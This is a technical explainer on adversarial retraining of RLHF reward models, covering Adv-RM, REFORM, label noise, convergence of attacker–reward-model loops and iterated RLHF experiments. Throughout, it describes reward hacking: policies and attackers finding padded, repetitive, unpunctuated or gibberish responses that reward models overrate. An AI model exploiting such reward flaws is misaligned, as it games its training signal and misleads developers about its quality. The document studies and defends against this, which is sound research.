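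### Adv-RM's automatic label

Adv-RM labels its exploits without a person or a judge. It marks every response that passes the filter described earlier as rejected. The filter requires an R1 score above the starting policy's average and a z-score above 1.96 for the disagreement, R1 − λ · R2. For the chosen response, Adv-RM uses an ordinary answer from the starting policy whose R1 score is above that policy's average but below the score of the attacker's response.

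The disagreement test depends mostly on R2, the second reward model. If a response scores above average on R1, its label depends almost entirely on whether its R2 score is among the lowest. Suppose λ is 10 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses. The disagreement then has a standard deviation of about 9.2, which puts the cutoff at about 18. A response with an R1 score of 0.5 passes if its R2 score is below about −1.8, and one with an R1 score of 3 passes if its R2 score is below about −1.5.

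Bukharin and colleagues tested in simulation whether disagreement predicts quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on the attacker's responses. Disagreement therefore accounted for almost none of the variation in quality in the first set and about half in the second. R1's scores were similar in the two sets, so they do not explain the stronger correlation. However, the attacker's responses had higher disagreement, and if they also varied more in quality, that alone would strengthen the correlation.

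The paper also leaves unclear which measure produced these figures, because it uses one symbol for both the plain difference between the two models and the weighted version. The −0.05 fits the plain difference better. The weighted version is mostly R2's score with the sign reversed, and R2 was trained to predict the gold reward, so a correlation near zero would mean that R2 had learned very little. Either way, the test supports using disagreement to label responses only when the disagreement is extreme.

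Neither the attacker nor the rule catches errors that both reward models share, so a padded answer that both overrate never enters the data as a rejected response. It may even enter as a chosen one, because R1 helps to select the chosen responses. If R1 gives long answers extra points, the ordinary answers it scores above average will tend to be long, and retraining will reinforce the bias. The rule can also fail when only R2 is wrong, since R2 may underrate a good but unusual answer that R1 scores correctly, and the rule then marks that answer as rejected.

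### What 200 wrong labels teach the reward model

People confirmed 79% to 100% of Adv-RM's attacks on the three published reward models, so 80% is a reasonable, cautious estimate of how often the automatic label is right. Out of 1,000 pairs, the rejected response would then be a real exploit in 800 and at least as good as the ordinary answer in the other 200. Annotators could also rate two responses equally good, so some of those 200 may be ties rather than reversed labels.

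Suppose one of the 200 responses answers the earlier question about boiling an egg with "six minutes then cold water". R1 correctly scores it 2.0, compared with 1.1 for a wordier answer, but R2 gives it a low score because of its clipped style. With the short answer labelled as rejected, the pair has a loss of 1.24, the same as the earlier pair whose rejected response repeated the question three times. Retraining therefore lowers the good answer's score as strongly as the exploit's.

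These errors all favour the ordinary response, so they don't cancel out. If a labeller instead made random mistakes on 20% of pairs, 800 would favour the ordinary response and 200 would favour the exploit. A reward model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would minimize its loss by scoring the ordinary response higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. With Adv-RM's rule, all 1,000 pairs favour the ordinary response, even over the 200 good answers, so training keeps widening the gap. If many of those good answers are short, the reward model learns that short answers are bad, and policy training can later exploit this by padding.

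The problem would barely show in overall accuracy. If the 1,000 pairs are added to 40,000 ordinary ones, the 200 wrong labels make up only 0.5% of the data. Wu flipped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Some of the random labels would have been right by chance, so the share of wrong labels was smaller than those fractions.

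Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels on the pairs with the largest score differences, the trained model's preference reversed on 23% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the smallest differences reversed it on 40%, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Adv-RM's wrong labels are also concentrated on one kind of data, unusual text that ordinary preference data rarely covers.

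People could catch much of this by checking a random sample. If they check 100 of the 1,000 pairs and confirm 80, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true share of correct labels is probably between 72% and 88%. Looking at the 20 failures would also show whether they share a feature, such as being short. *CleanRM* goes further and trains on a small set of clean labels together with a larger noisy set, though it was designed for ordinary preference data.

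### Adding pairs or penalizing score increases

Adv-RM and REFORM both add their exploits to the training data as new preference pairs. Tamber and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss. They make one small edit to each response in a training batch, such as a typo, a swapped token or an inserted sentence, and penalize the reward model if the edit raises the score:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

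Here r is the reward model's score and w sets the strength of the penalty. If a typo raises a response's score from 0.4 to 1.0, the penalty is 0.36w. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty. The method assumes only that the edit didn't improve the response, so it doesn't require a label comparing the edited response with some other answer. This assumption is safe for typos but less so for substitutions that fit the context, which might improve the response.

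The penalty also carries less risk of pushing scores too far. It stops applying once the edited response no longer outscores the original, whereas the loss on a preference pair keeps pushing the scores apart even after the reward model ranks the pair correctly. But the penalty requires an original to compare with. An Adv-RM exploit is new text with no clean version, so it has to be trained on as part of a preference pair.

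Another of their methods, projected gradient descent, shifts the numerical representation of each token slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The reward model then trains on both the original and the shifted version. The text itself doesn't change, so the original label still applies. This reduced the success rate of typo attacks only modestly, from 93% to 89%.

Combining this method with typos, token swaps and inserted sentences worked much better. The success rate fell from 93% to 63% for typo attacks and from 95% to 65% for gradient-guided token swaps. For attacks using words that fit the context, it fell only from 99% to 97%, but the average number of edits needed rose from 49 to 83. Average accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary preferences fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

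### Retraining from scratch or continuing

Bukharin and colleagues train a new reward model from scratch on the original preference data and the adversarial pairs together. Training one of their 8-billion-parameter reward models takes 32 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for the attacker, so continuing from the old reward model would save at most about a seventh of the round's GPU-hours.

Pathmanathan and Huang used PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset, to compare training from scratch with two options that need less compute. The table shows how often each reward model ranked ordinary test pairs correctly.

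| Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.75% |
| Trained from scratch on old and new pairs | 67.01% |
| Original, further trained on new pairs only | 51.51% |
| Original, further trained on new pairs with a penalty for changing its internal representations | 52.32% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so both options that use less compute erased almost everything the reward model had learned about ordinary responses. Accuracy was 1.74 points lower after training from scratch, but that difference could easily be chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points on 512 test pairs.

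However, the comparison changes both the starting point and the training data. The model trained from scratch saw the old and new pairs, while the other two saw only the new pairs during their extra training. The collapse may therefore come from leaving out the old data, and further training of the original model on a mix of old and new pairs might have worked. Further training isn't always this destructive. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), further training on altered responses designed to reduce three biases lowered the RewardBench score by only about 0.9%. *RewardExplainer* also trains the existing reward model further on its targeted pairs alone, so developers who use its approach should check accuracy on ordinary responses.

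### Which pairs to attack and how many to add

REFORM attacks only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margin. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that these pairs have a large influence on what a reward model learns. Although a pair with a low loss barely changes the model during training, the new pairs have a high loss because REFORM keeps a new response only if it reverses the original ranking.

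Selecting pairs with a large margin may also make the labels more reliable. If the chosen response is in fact much better than the rejected one, distorting either probably won't change which is better. But the margin comes from the reward model's own scores, so some of the selected pairs may have been mislabelled before any distortion.

Each selected pair can produce two new ones. The first ranks a distorted version of the chosen response above the original rejected response, and the second ranks the original chosen response above a distorted version of the rejected one. On Anthropic's data, this increased the training set by almost exactly 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. If REFORM generates one distorted version of each response, that is the largest increase possible, so either nearly every distorted response reversed the ranking or the published total includes some that did not.

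The retrained reward models generally lost less accuracy than the originals when a language model padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but they did slightly worse when it capitalized harmful words. REFORM was also more robust on average than RRM, which expanded the same dataset to 340,296 pairs by creating extra pairs from responses to other prompts.

Adv-RM adds about 1,000 pairs. In simulation, Bukharin and colleagues varied this number, trained a policy against each resulting reward model and compared the final gold reward. About 1,000 pairs gave the highest gold reward, and adding more lowered it. They suggest that the reward model overfits when given more pairs because the attacker's responses are too similar to one another.

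Wrong labels are a less likely explanation here, because 99% of the attacks in the simulation were real exploits according to the gold reward. With published reward models, where the share can be closer to 80%, a larger batch would add more wrong labels as well as more repetition. The best number of examples is probably higher when the exploits are more varied. A thousand may be too many if they all show the same missing punctuation.

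### Signs of over-correction

A reward model has over-corrected when it rejects good responses because they resemble exploits. Adv-RM's data makes this mistake easy to learn because the strange text is always in the rejected response. A reward model could rank all 1,000 pairs correctly by learning that anything unusual is bad. It would then give low scores to a terse but correct answer, or a poem without punctuation.

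REFORM's data partly protects against this because misspelled, rambling text appears in both preferred and rejected responses. In one pair, a badly written refusal is preferred to a fluent harmful answer, and in another, a badly written harmful answer is rejected. Strange writing no longer predicts the label, so the reward model has to rely on the content. It could also learn not to penalize bad writing. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this does little harm, because policy training keeps the policy close to a starting policy that writes well. This argument is weaker when the KL penalty is as small as the one Bai and colleagues used.

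A reward model can be over-corrected without any change in its overall accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested an existing method that adjusts a trained reward model's scores for response length. The test used RM-Bench, which has an easy set, where the better response also has the more attractive style, and a hard set, where the worse response does. The adjustment raised one reward model's accuracy on the hard set from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the easy set from 88.4% to 59.6%. The reward model had gone from overrating style to underrating it, while its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

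The same check works after adversarial retraining. If the exploits lacked punctuation, developers can test the new reward model on pairs where the response without punctuation is better and on pairs where it is worse. Accuracy should improve on the second group and stay about the same on the first. These pairs need human labels or a reliable check, because R2 may have caused good unpunctuated answers to be marked as rejected.

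Removing a preference completely can also be a mistake, since people may share some of it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measures how strongly reward models and people favour responses with a given feature. Further training reduced the reward model's preference for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. Its preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, compared with 20.9% for people. Both stayed above the human figures, so the reward model hadn't over-corrected.

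Adv-RM's own results show a small overall gain on RewardBench, from 83.3% to 84.0%, with mixed changes by category.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat-Hard | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

The fall in Chat, the category with the highest accuracy, could be a mild sign of over-correction, but it's too small to tell. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so these figures are not an independent test. They do suggest that adding adversarial pairs needn't reduce accuracy on ordinary responses, at least in this study.

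A reward model that performs worse on ordinary held-out pairs isn't always worse for training policies. Tamber and colleagues tried a stronger version of their combined method, and the resulting reward model had a higher loss on these pairs than the unmodified one. A judge model still preferred the policies trained against the new reward model. Shinoda and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy often produced weaker policies than smaller models with a bias correction. Developers therefore also need to train a policy against the new reward model and evaluate the results with a different judge.

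## Whether repeated rounds converge

Retraining can remove the exploits an attacker has found, but the next search targets a retrained reward model with its own flaws. Whether this process ends depends on how the attacker and the reward model change in response to each other, so researchers often describe it as a game.

### The loop as a min-max problem

Let r be the reward model's score, g the gold reward, y the attacker's response and y₀ a reference response to the same prompt, such as an ordinary answer from the starting policy. The reward model overrates y by

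overrating = [r(y) − r(y₀)] − [g(y) − g(y₀)]

In the earlier example, the repeated question scored 0.9 points above the ordinary answer. If its gold reward is 2.5 points below the ordinary answer's, the reward model overrates it by 3.4 points. The formula needs a reference response because only differences between scores have meaning.

The loop as a whole aims to solve

minimize over r the maximum over y of the overrating, averaged over prompts

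The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses a response after seeing the reward model. If the worst overrating falls to zero, no response worse than the reference can outscore it. But a reward model could also achieve this by giving every response except the reference a very low score. The original preference data has to stay in training partly to rule out this useless solution.

Developers can't solve the problem directly because they don't know g for every possible response. Retraining instead minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs collected so far, and those pairs cover only the flaws that a search has already found.

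### What convergence could mean

In the strictest sense, the loop has converged when no possible response still exploits the reward model. Nobody can check this by trying every response, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of just 100 tokens.

Convergence can also have a weaker meaning, that the attacks' average success rate over many rounds is low. Some of those rounds, possibly including the last, may still produce a bad reward model.

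Developers observe something even weaker, which is that their own attacker stops finding exploits. Adv-RM's attacker might stop because the reward model has improved, because the second reward model shares its remaining flaws, or because the reinforcement learning run failed. Another attacker, such as TOMPA, which uses gibberish, might then succeed immediately.

### A case where the loop must end

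Suppose retraining always picks from a finite list of N reward models, and four conditions hold:

1. Every label is correct.
2. The attacker finds an exploit whenever the current reward model has one.
3. At least one model on the list has no exploits.
4. Retraining picks a model that ranks every pair collected so far correctly.

If the attacker finds no exploit in a round, the current model has none and the loop ends. Otherwise, the attacker finds a pair that the model ranks wrongly. That pair stays in the data, so retraining never picks this model again. A model without exploits ranks every pair correctly, so no round eliminates it. At most N − 1 models have exploits, so the loop needs at most N − 1 rounds of retraining.

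Attacking a majority vote of all the remaining models would be faster. If the vote ranks a pair wrongly, at least half of those models do too, and the correct label eliminates every model that ranked the pair wrongly. A list of 1,000 models would then need at most 9 rounds instead of 999.

Neither bound is useful for a neural network. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each has 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings. Even if each round ruled out half of the remaining settings, the loop could take 128 billion rounds. The real number could be far smaller, because one label against a repeated prompt may teach the network to reject repetition in general. The number of rounds depends mainly on how well the network generalizes, which this argument gives no way to predict.

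The four conditions also fail in practice. If each label has an 80% chance of being correct, ten labels are all correct only 11% of the time, and a single wrong label can eliminate the model that developers want. Attackers miss exploits, and gradient training may leave some old pairs in the wrong order. Every model on the list may have exploits. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if no available reward model can match human preferences exactly, RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. In that case, the reward model that best fits one policy's responses is generally not the best fit for the next policy's.

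### Three exploits and a reward model that forgets

A smaller example shows how the loop can end or fail to end. Suppose there are only three types of exploit: repeating the question, leaving out punctuation and burying nonsense in a long answer. The reward model either blocks a type or leaves it open, and all three start open. Retraining blocks exactly the types that appear in the data.

| Round | Exploit found | Blocked afterwards, keeping all data | Blocked afterwards, keeping only the latest data |
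|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition |
| 2 | Missing punctuation | Repetition, missing punctuation | Missing punctuation |
| 3 | Buried nonsense | All three | Buried nonsense |
| 4 | None with all data, repetition with only the latest | All three | Repetition |

The loop ends after three rounds if the reward model is retrained on all the data collected so far. The elimination argument allows up to seven rounds because there are eight possible reward models, but each exploit happens to rule out half of those that remain. If the reward model is retrained on only the latest data, each round undoes the previous correction, and the attacker can cycle through the same exploits forever.

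Real reward models don't forget this completely. Wolf and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on the latest round's preferences still did much better in the fourth round than in the first, though training on the data from every round worked better.

Keeping all the data doesn't help if the reward model can block only two of the three exploit types at once. An attacker who moves second uses the unblocked type and succeeds in every round. If developers choose at random which two types to block, and the attacker has to commit without seeing the choice, any attack succeeds one time in three on average. Neither side can do better, because an attacker who picks a type at random also succeeds one time in three on average, whichever two are blocked.

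Policy training is much closer to the version in which the attacker moves second. The policy receives thousands of scores from one fixed reward model, so it has many chances to find the open type. A random choice made once, before training starts, therefore gives little protection.

There is some evidence that limited capacity matters outside this toy case. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulated iterated RLHF with small neural networks as reward models. The policy was particularly likely to drift from the best behaviour when the network was too small to represent true quality, and larger networks could substantially improve the result.

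### Settling on a reward model that is still wrong

A loop can also converge without fixing the reward model. Research on performative prediction studies this possibility for any model whose use changes the data it later receives. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labeling that policy's responses and retraining on those labels produces the same reward model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest possible loss on the data its own use produces.

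Gauthier and colleagues prove that a simple version of iterated RLHF can converge to a poor result. The following example reduces their argument to one dimension, with invented numbers. Responses differ only in their level of detail s, and true quality is 10 · e^(−0.3(s − 3)²), which peaks at 10 when s is 3. The reward model can only learn a straight line, w · s. The policy maximizes w · s − 0.1s², where the second term stands in for the KL penalty, so it chooses s = 5w.

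If w starts small, the loop settles at a detail level of about 4.7. The reward model gives that response a score of 4.4, which matches its true quality, so retraining on it leaves the reward model unchanged, even though the policy's quality is less than half of what it could be. The same reward model would give the best response only 2.8, and would give a response with s = 6 a score of 5.6, when its true quality is 0.7. A dedicated attacker could find the second error, but a straight line can't correct it without also lowering the score of the best response.

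Wolf and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem that gives conditions under which retraining must approach a single stable model. The loss must be smooth and curve upward everywhere by at least a minimum amount, which gives it a single lowest point. A small change in the reward model must also cause only a small change in the policy's responses. If the responses are insensitive enough relative to the curvature of the loss, each round shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed factor. For example, if each round halves the distance, ten rounds remove 99.9% of it.

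Wolf and colleagues note that policy training generally breaks the condition on small changes. They used a KL penalty of λ = 0.0001. Under the formula for ideal policy training given earlier, raising one response's score by 0.001 at that penalty multiplies its probability relative to the others by e^10, or about 22,000. At λ = 0.3, the same change raises that relative probability by only 0.3%. A stronger KL penalty therefore makes the loop more likely to settle, but also limits how much the policy can improve.

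### What learning from all past attacks guarantees

The adversarial loop closely resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for training a controller to imitate an expert, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A controller trained only on an expert's demonstrations sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the expert makes so few. DAgger therefore runs the current controller, asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, adds the answers to all the earlier data and retrains. For a reward model, the attack corresponds to running the controller, and the labeller corresponds to the expert.

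DAgger's guarantee comes from no-regret learning. Let rᵢ be the reward model in round i and Lᵢ the loss on the exploits found against it. Over K rounds, a no-regret method ensures that

average of Lᵢ(rᵢ) − lowest average of Lᵢ(r) for any single r ≤ γ(K)

where γ(K) shrinks to zero as K grows. In other words, the sequence of reward models does almost as well on average as the best single model that developers could have picked after seeing all the attacks.

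The guarantee covers the average over rounds, so the last round can still be bad. Suppose the best single model would have had an average loss of 0.10 over ten rounds and γ(10) is 0.09. The sequence's average loss can then be at most 0.19. Nine rounds at 0.10 followed by a final round at 1.00 would meet that limit exactly. The theorem guarantees only that at least one round has a loss of 0.19 or less. Ross and colleagues therefore return the controller that performs best in validation, and they note that a controller picked at random from the sequence has the same guarantee.

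Developers of reward models could do the same by saving the model from each round and comparing how often fresh attacks succeed against each one. The next round's attack already measures this rate, so only the last model needs an extra attack.

The guarantee is also limited by how good the best single reward model is. If every available model overrates long answers, the average loss can stay high even with zero regret.

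In one of their experiments, Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, adding one lap of data in each of 20 rounds. A controller trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, whereas after 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller never fell off the track. The experiment suited the theory well because the controller was linear and its training loss was strongly convex, meaning the loss had the minimum upward curvature described above. The track also stayed the same, whereas an attacker adapts to each new reward model.

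The example with three exploits shows what can go wrong without a suitable loss. Suppose the reward model can block only two types of exploit and always blocks the two most common in the data so far. The attacker uses the third and succeeds in every round. Over time the attacks divide evenly among the three types, so any fixed choice of two would have failed in only a third of the rounds. This gap in failure rates never shrinks, even though the reward model is retrained on all the data. Choosing which two to block at random, with weights based on past attacks, can close the gap, but only if the attacker has to commit to an exploit before seeing each choice.

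### Why small simultaneous steps can spiral

In the rounds described so far, one side finishes training before the other responds. If both sides take small gradient steps at the same time, they can circle around a solution while moving steadily away from it. The standard example is a game with payoff xy, where one side chooses x to minimize the payoff and the other chooses y to maximize it.

Let x be how strongly the reward model favours length and y how much longer than usual the attacker's responses are. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0, where the reward model ignores length and the attacker writes answers of normal length. With a step size of η, the updates are

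new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring both and adding them gives

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the terms containing xy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is greater than one for any step size. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and is 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

In the length example, the attacker first writes longer answers because the reward model scores them higher. Retraining overcorrects, so the reward model then scores short answers higher. The attacker switches to short answers, retraining overcorrects again, and each swing is larger than the last.

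Averaging can remove most of this error. Each step changes y by ηx, so the average of x over K steps is the total change in y divided by ηK. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and a starting distance of 1, the final distance is 1.65, but the average of x is within 0.027 of zero. Longer runs need smaller steps, because with η = 0.1 the spiral eventually grows so fast that the average moves away from zero too. Other remedies, such as replaying old attacks or slowing down one side's updates, are meant to stabilize the training itself.

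Averaging helps only if developers train the policy against the average rather than against the last reward model. For neural networks, this usually means averaging the scores of several reward models, and the result depends on how low each model scores the exploits it blocks. Suppose three reward models each leave a different one of the three exploit types open, and each scores the ordinary answer 1.0 and its open exploit 2.0. If they score blocked exploits −1.5, every type averages −0.33, which is below the ordinary answer, so the average blocks all three. With a score of 0.8 for blocked exploits, every type averages 1.2 and all three stay open.

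Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of the reward models from all rounds so far. With reward models of 70 million parameters, this did no better than using the latest one alone. By the fourth round, averaging models of 160 million parameters came close to the results of retraining on all the data.

### How many labels the theory asks for

Theory on online preference learning gives firmer numbers, though mostly in terms of how many labels are needed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a loop that samples two responses from the current policy, obtains one label, adds the pair to all the earlier ones and updates the reward model and policy. Over T labels, the policy's total shortfall from the best possible policy, called regret, grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per label therefore falls in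 proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many labels.

Including the KL penalty in the measure of success gives much better bounds. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which regret grows only with log T. For 10,000 labels, √T is 100 and log T is about 9, though the constants also matter. The paper argues that sampling from the policy that currently looks best is enough for efficient learning, without deliberate exploration.

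The final policy can be bad even when average regret is low. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) therefore analyses the quality of the response the process finally selects, which is closer to what matters when developers release a model.

None of these results bounds how many rounds it takes before a dedicated attacker can find no more exploits. They measure the quality of the policy's own responses, so a flaw in the reward model that the policy never reaches adds no regret. Each of their rounds also adds much less data, with a single label in the first analysis compared with about 1,000 new pairs in Adv-RM.

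### Assuming the worst about a fixed dataset

Some methods use a similar min-max formula without collecting any new labels. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the adversary chooses a reward model instead of a response. It looks for one that fits the existing preference data but gives the policy a low score. The policy maximizes, and the adversary minimizes,

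c · [average r for the policy − average r for a baseline − λ · KL] + loss of r on the data

The baseline can be the preferred responses in the dataset, and c sets how much weight the adversary's objective gives to lowering the policy's score relative to fitting the data.

Suppose two reward models fit the data almost equally well, with losses of 0.30 and 0.32. The first gives an unusual response 3 points more than the baseline, and the second gives it 1 point less. With c = 0.1 and no KL penalty, a policy that writes this response gets a total of 0.60 under the first and 0.22 under the second. The adversary picks the second because its total is lower. A policy that keeps to baseline answers gets 0.30, so it does better. With c = 0.001, the totals for the unusual response are 0.303 and 0.319. The adversary now picks the first reward model, and the unusual response does slightly better than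 the baseline.

This pessimism keeps the policy away from responses that the data barely covers, whether they are exploits or unusually good answers. It doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't repair the reward model as an adversarial loop can, but it also doesn't need an attacker to find each flaw first.

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall from any chosen comparison policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs. The dataset has to cover the comparison policy's responses well, but it doesn't have to cover bad responses. The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the available reward models. The constant of proportionality includes (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of the scores. When R is 5, this factor is about 22,000, and offsetting it alone would take about 500 million preference pairs. The theorem therefore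 explains why pessimism can work but doesn't give a useful estimate of how much data a real system needs.

Under further conditions, the min-max problem reduces to training the policy directly on preference pairs while also training it to imitate baseline responses. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, and a single label marking a as better than b. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, only pushes the probability of b to zero. It could leave half the probability on c, the worst of the three. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to a.

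## How many rounds help and when to stop

The theory doesn't predict how many rounds a real loop needs, so developers have to rely on experiments. Two studies that ran several rounds found that most of the benefit came early. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF and saw the gains flatten after the third. Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. Neither study shows that the final reward model had no exploits left. Older work on language tasks also suggests that adversarial data can keep helping for much longer.

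### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues used small models, which let them repeat each experiment many times. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in a second set of runs. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward.

In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. A new reward model learned from these pairs, and a policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every method with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

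In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from the starting policy, and it eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at those distances. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed over the rounds, but by less each time, and some overoptimization remained at the end with every method tested.

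Gains can shrink from round to round even if the loop has not reached a limit. In the formula that Gao and colleagues derived for repeated rounds, the second round adds 0.69 · β · d to the gold score, the third 0.41 · β · d and the fourth 0.29 · β · d. The fourth round adds about 40% as much as the second, but the total never stops growing. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, whereas the best runs here restarted the policy every time.

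Average scores can also hide some of the remaining overoptimization, because policy training depends heavily on the few responses that score highest. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the gold model scores half of 100 responses −1 and the other half 1, while the reward model scores 99 of them −0.1 and the other 9.9. The means are equal and the standard deviations nearly so, but policy training would strongly favor a single response that the gold model doesn't score unusually high. The measure they used, maximum mean discrepancy, detects this kind of difference. In every round it rose again as the policy moved far from the starting policy, and it rose fastest in the first round.

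A low discrepancy is weaker evidence than a high one, because the measure ignores which response received which score. If the gold scores were spread symmetrically around their mean, a reward model that ranked every response backwards would still have a discrepancy of zero.

### Whether the gain is only more data

A reward model trained on the data from all four rounds learns from 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues had already shown that more preference data reduces overoptimization, so repeating the loop might just be a slow way of collecting more data. Wolf and colleagues tested three ways of using the pairs, two of which kept the amount constant:

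- Keep all the pairs collected so far.
- Keep only the 1,000 pairs from the latest round.
- Draw an equal sample from every round, for a total of 1,000 pairs. In the fourth round, that means 250 pairs from each.

All three restarted the policy from the starting policy in every round. Comparing them separates three possible causes of the gain.

| Comparison | What changes | Effect on the gold reward |
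|---|---|---|
| Latest pairs only, fourth round against first | Which policy wrote the responses | Large improvement, with no collapse beyond 200 nats |
| Equal sample against latest pairs only, fourth round | Whether the pairs come from several policies or one | Slight improvement |
| All pairs against equal sample, fourth round | 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000 | Clear improvement, mostly between 50 and 200 nats |

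The gain therefore can't come only from more data. The runs that used only the latest pairs had four seeds instead of eight, but the equal sample had all eight and also did much better than the first round while using the same number of pairs.

The amount of data mattered too, and keeping all of it gave the best results from the second round onwards. Wolf and colleagues also tried an equal sample in which every instruction appeared once. It did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats, so repeated instructions explain little of the shortfall.

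The study has no run with 4,000 pairs from the starting policy alone, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of keeping all the data depends on where the responses came from. The closest evidence is an earlier test by Bai and colleagues, which compared two runs with equal amounts of data. The run that included responses from later policies did better.

Discarding old pairs also saves less than it seems to. By the fourth round, developers have paid for 4,000 labels whether they use them or not, so discarding pairs only reduces the compute needed to train the reward model. Over four rounds, training on everything takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of compute, compared with 4 units for training on a constant amount of data each round. The difference matters little if training the policy takes several times as much compute as training the reward model.

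The results may overstate how much a large developer would gain from each round. The first reward model here was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. A reward model already trained on 100,000 comparisons probably improves less from another thousand, unless those cover mistakes that the earlier data missed.

### Combining reward models and restarting the policy

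Developers can combine the reward models from different rounds instead of combining the data. Averaging the models' scores, as described earlier, came close to retraining on all the data only with the larger reward models. Wolf and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the lowest of the models' scores. They also averaged the models' weights to make a single network, which did about as well as the latest reward model alone when the models were smaller.

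Taking the lowest of the reward models' scores can block exploits that averaging the scores lets through. In the earlier example with three reward models, when blocked exploits scored 0.8, every exploit averaged 1.2 and beat the ordinary answer's 1.0. Each exploit's lowest score would be 0.8, so it would lose. But a single reward model that wrongly gives a good answer a low score can make that answer lose too. Both methods require running every reward model on every response, whereas averaging the models' weights leaves only one model to run.

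Developers also have to choose where each new policy starts:

- Restarting from the starting policy discards all earlier policy training.
- Continuing from the latest policy keeps everything it has learned, including its exploits.
- Interpolation averages the weights of the latest policy with those of the policy from which the previous round began. With equal weighting, the second round would begin halfway between the starting policy and the first trained policy.

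Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the initial policy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. With the same method of sampling data, results improved in every round when the policy was restarted. They attribute the failure without restarts to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. When a policy almost always writes the same kind of answer, reinforcement learning has few better answers to reward.

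Interpolation improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward models, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or outperform restarting with more rounds. They didn't test this, and it would probably depend on stopping each round before the policy had overoptimized too much.

If developers restart every time, each policy except the last serves mainly to reveal the reward model's flaws. Iterated RLHF then has much the same structure as the adversarial loop, with an ordinary policy as the attacker.

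### Adv-RM's rounds and what they cost

The success rate of Adv-RM's attack, as judged by DeepSeek-R1, fell over the rounds. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and Bukharin and colleagues ended the loop there.

In the Adv-RM experiments, policies trained against reward models that had gone through two rounds were generally the best, and further rounds added very little. This is partly because an attacker that rarely succeeds finds few new exploits, so the lack of improvement may come from the attack's limits as much as from the reward model's quality. The policies were scored with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which Adv-RM itself had exploited, so the comparison could miss flaws that this model shares with the reward models under test.

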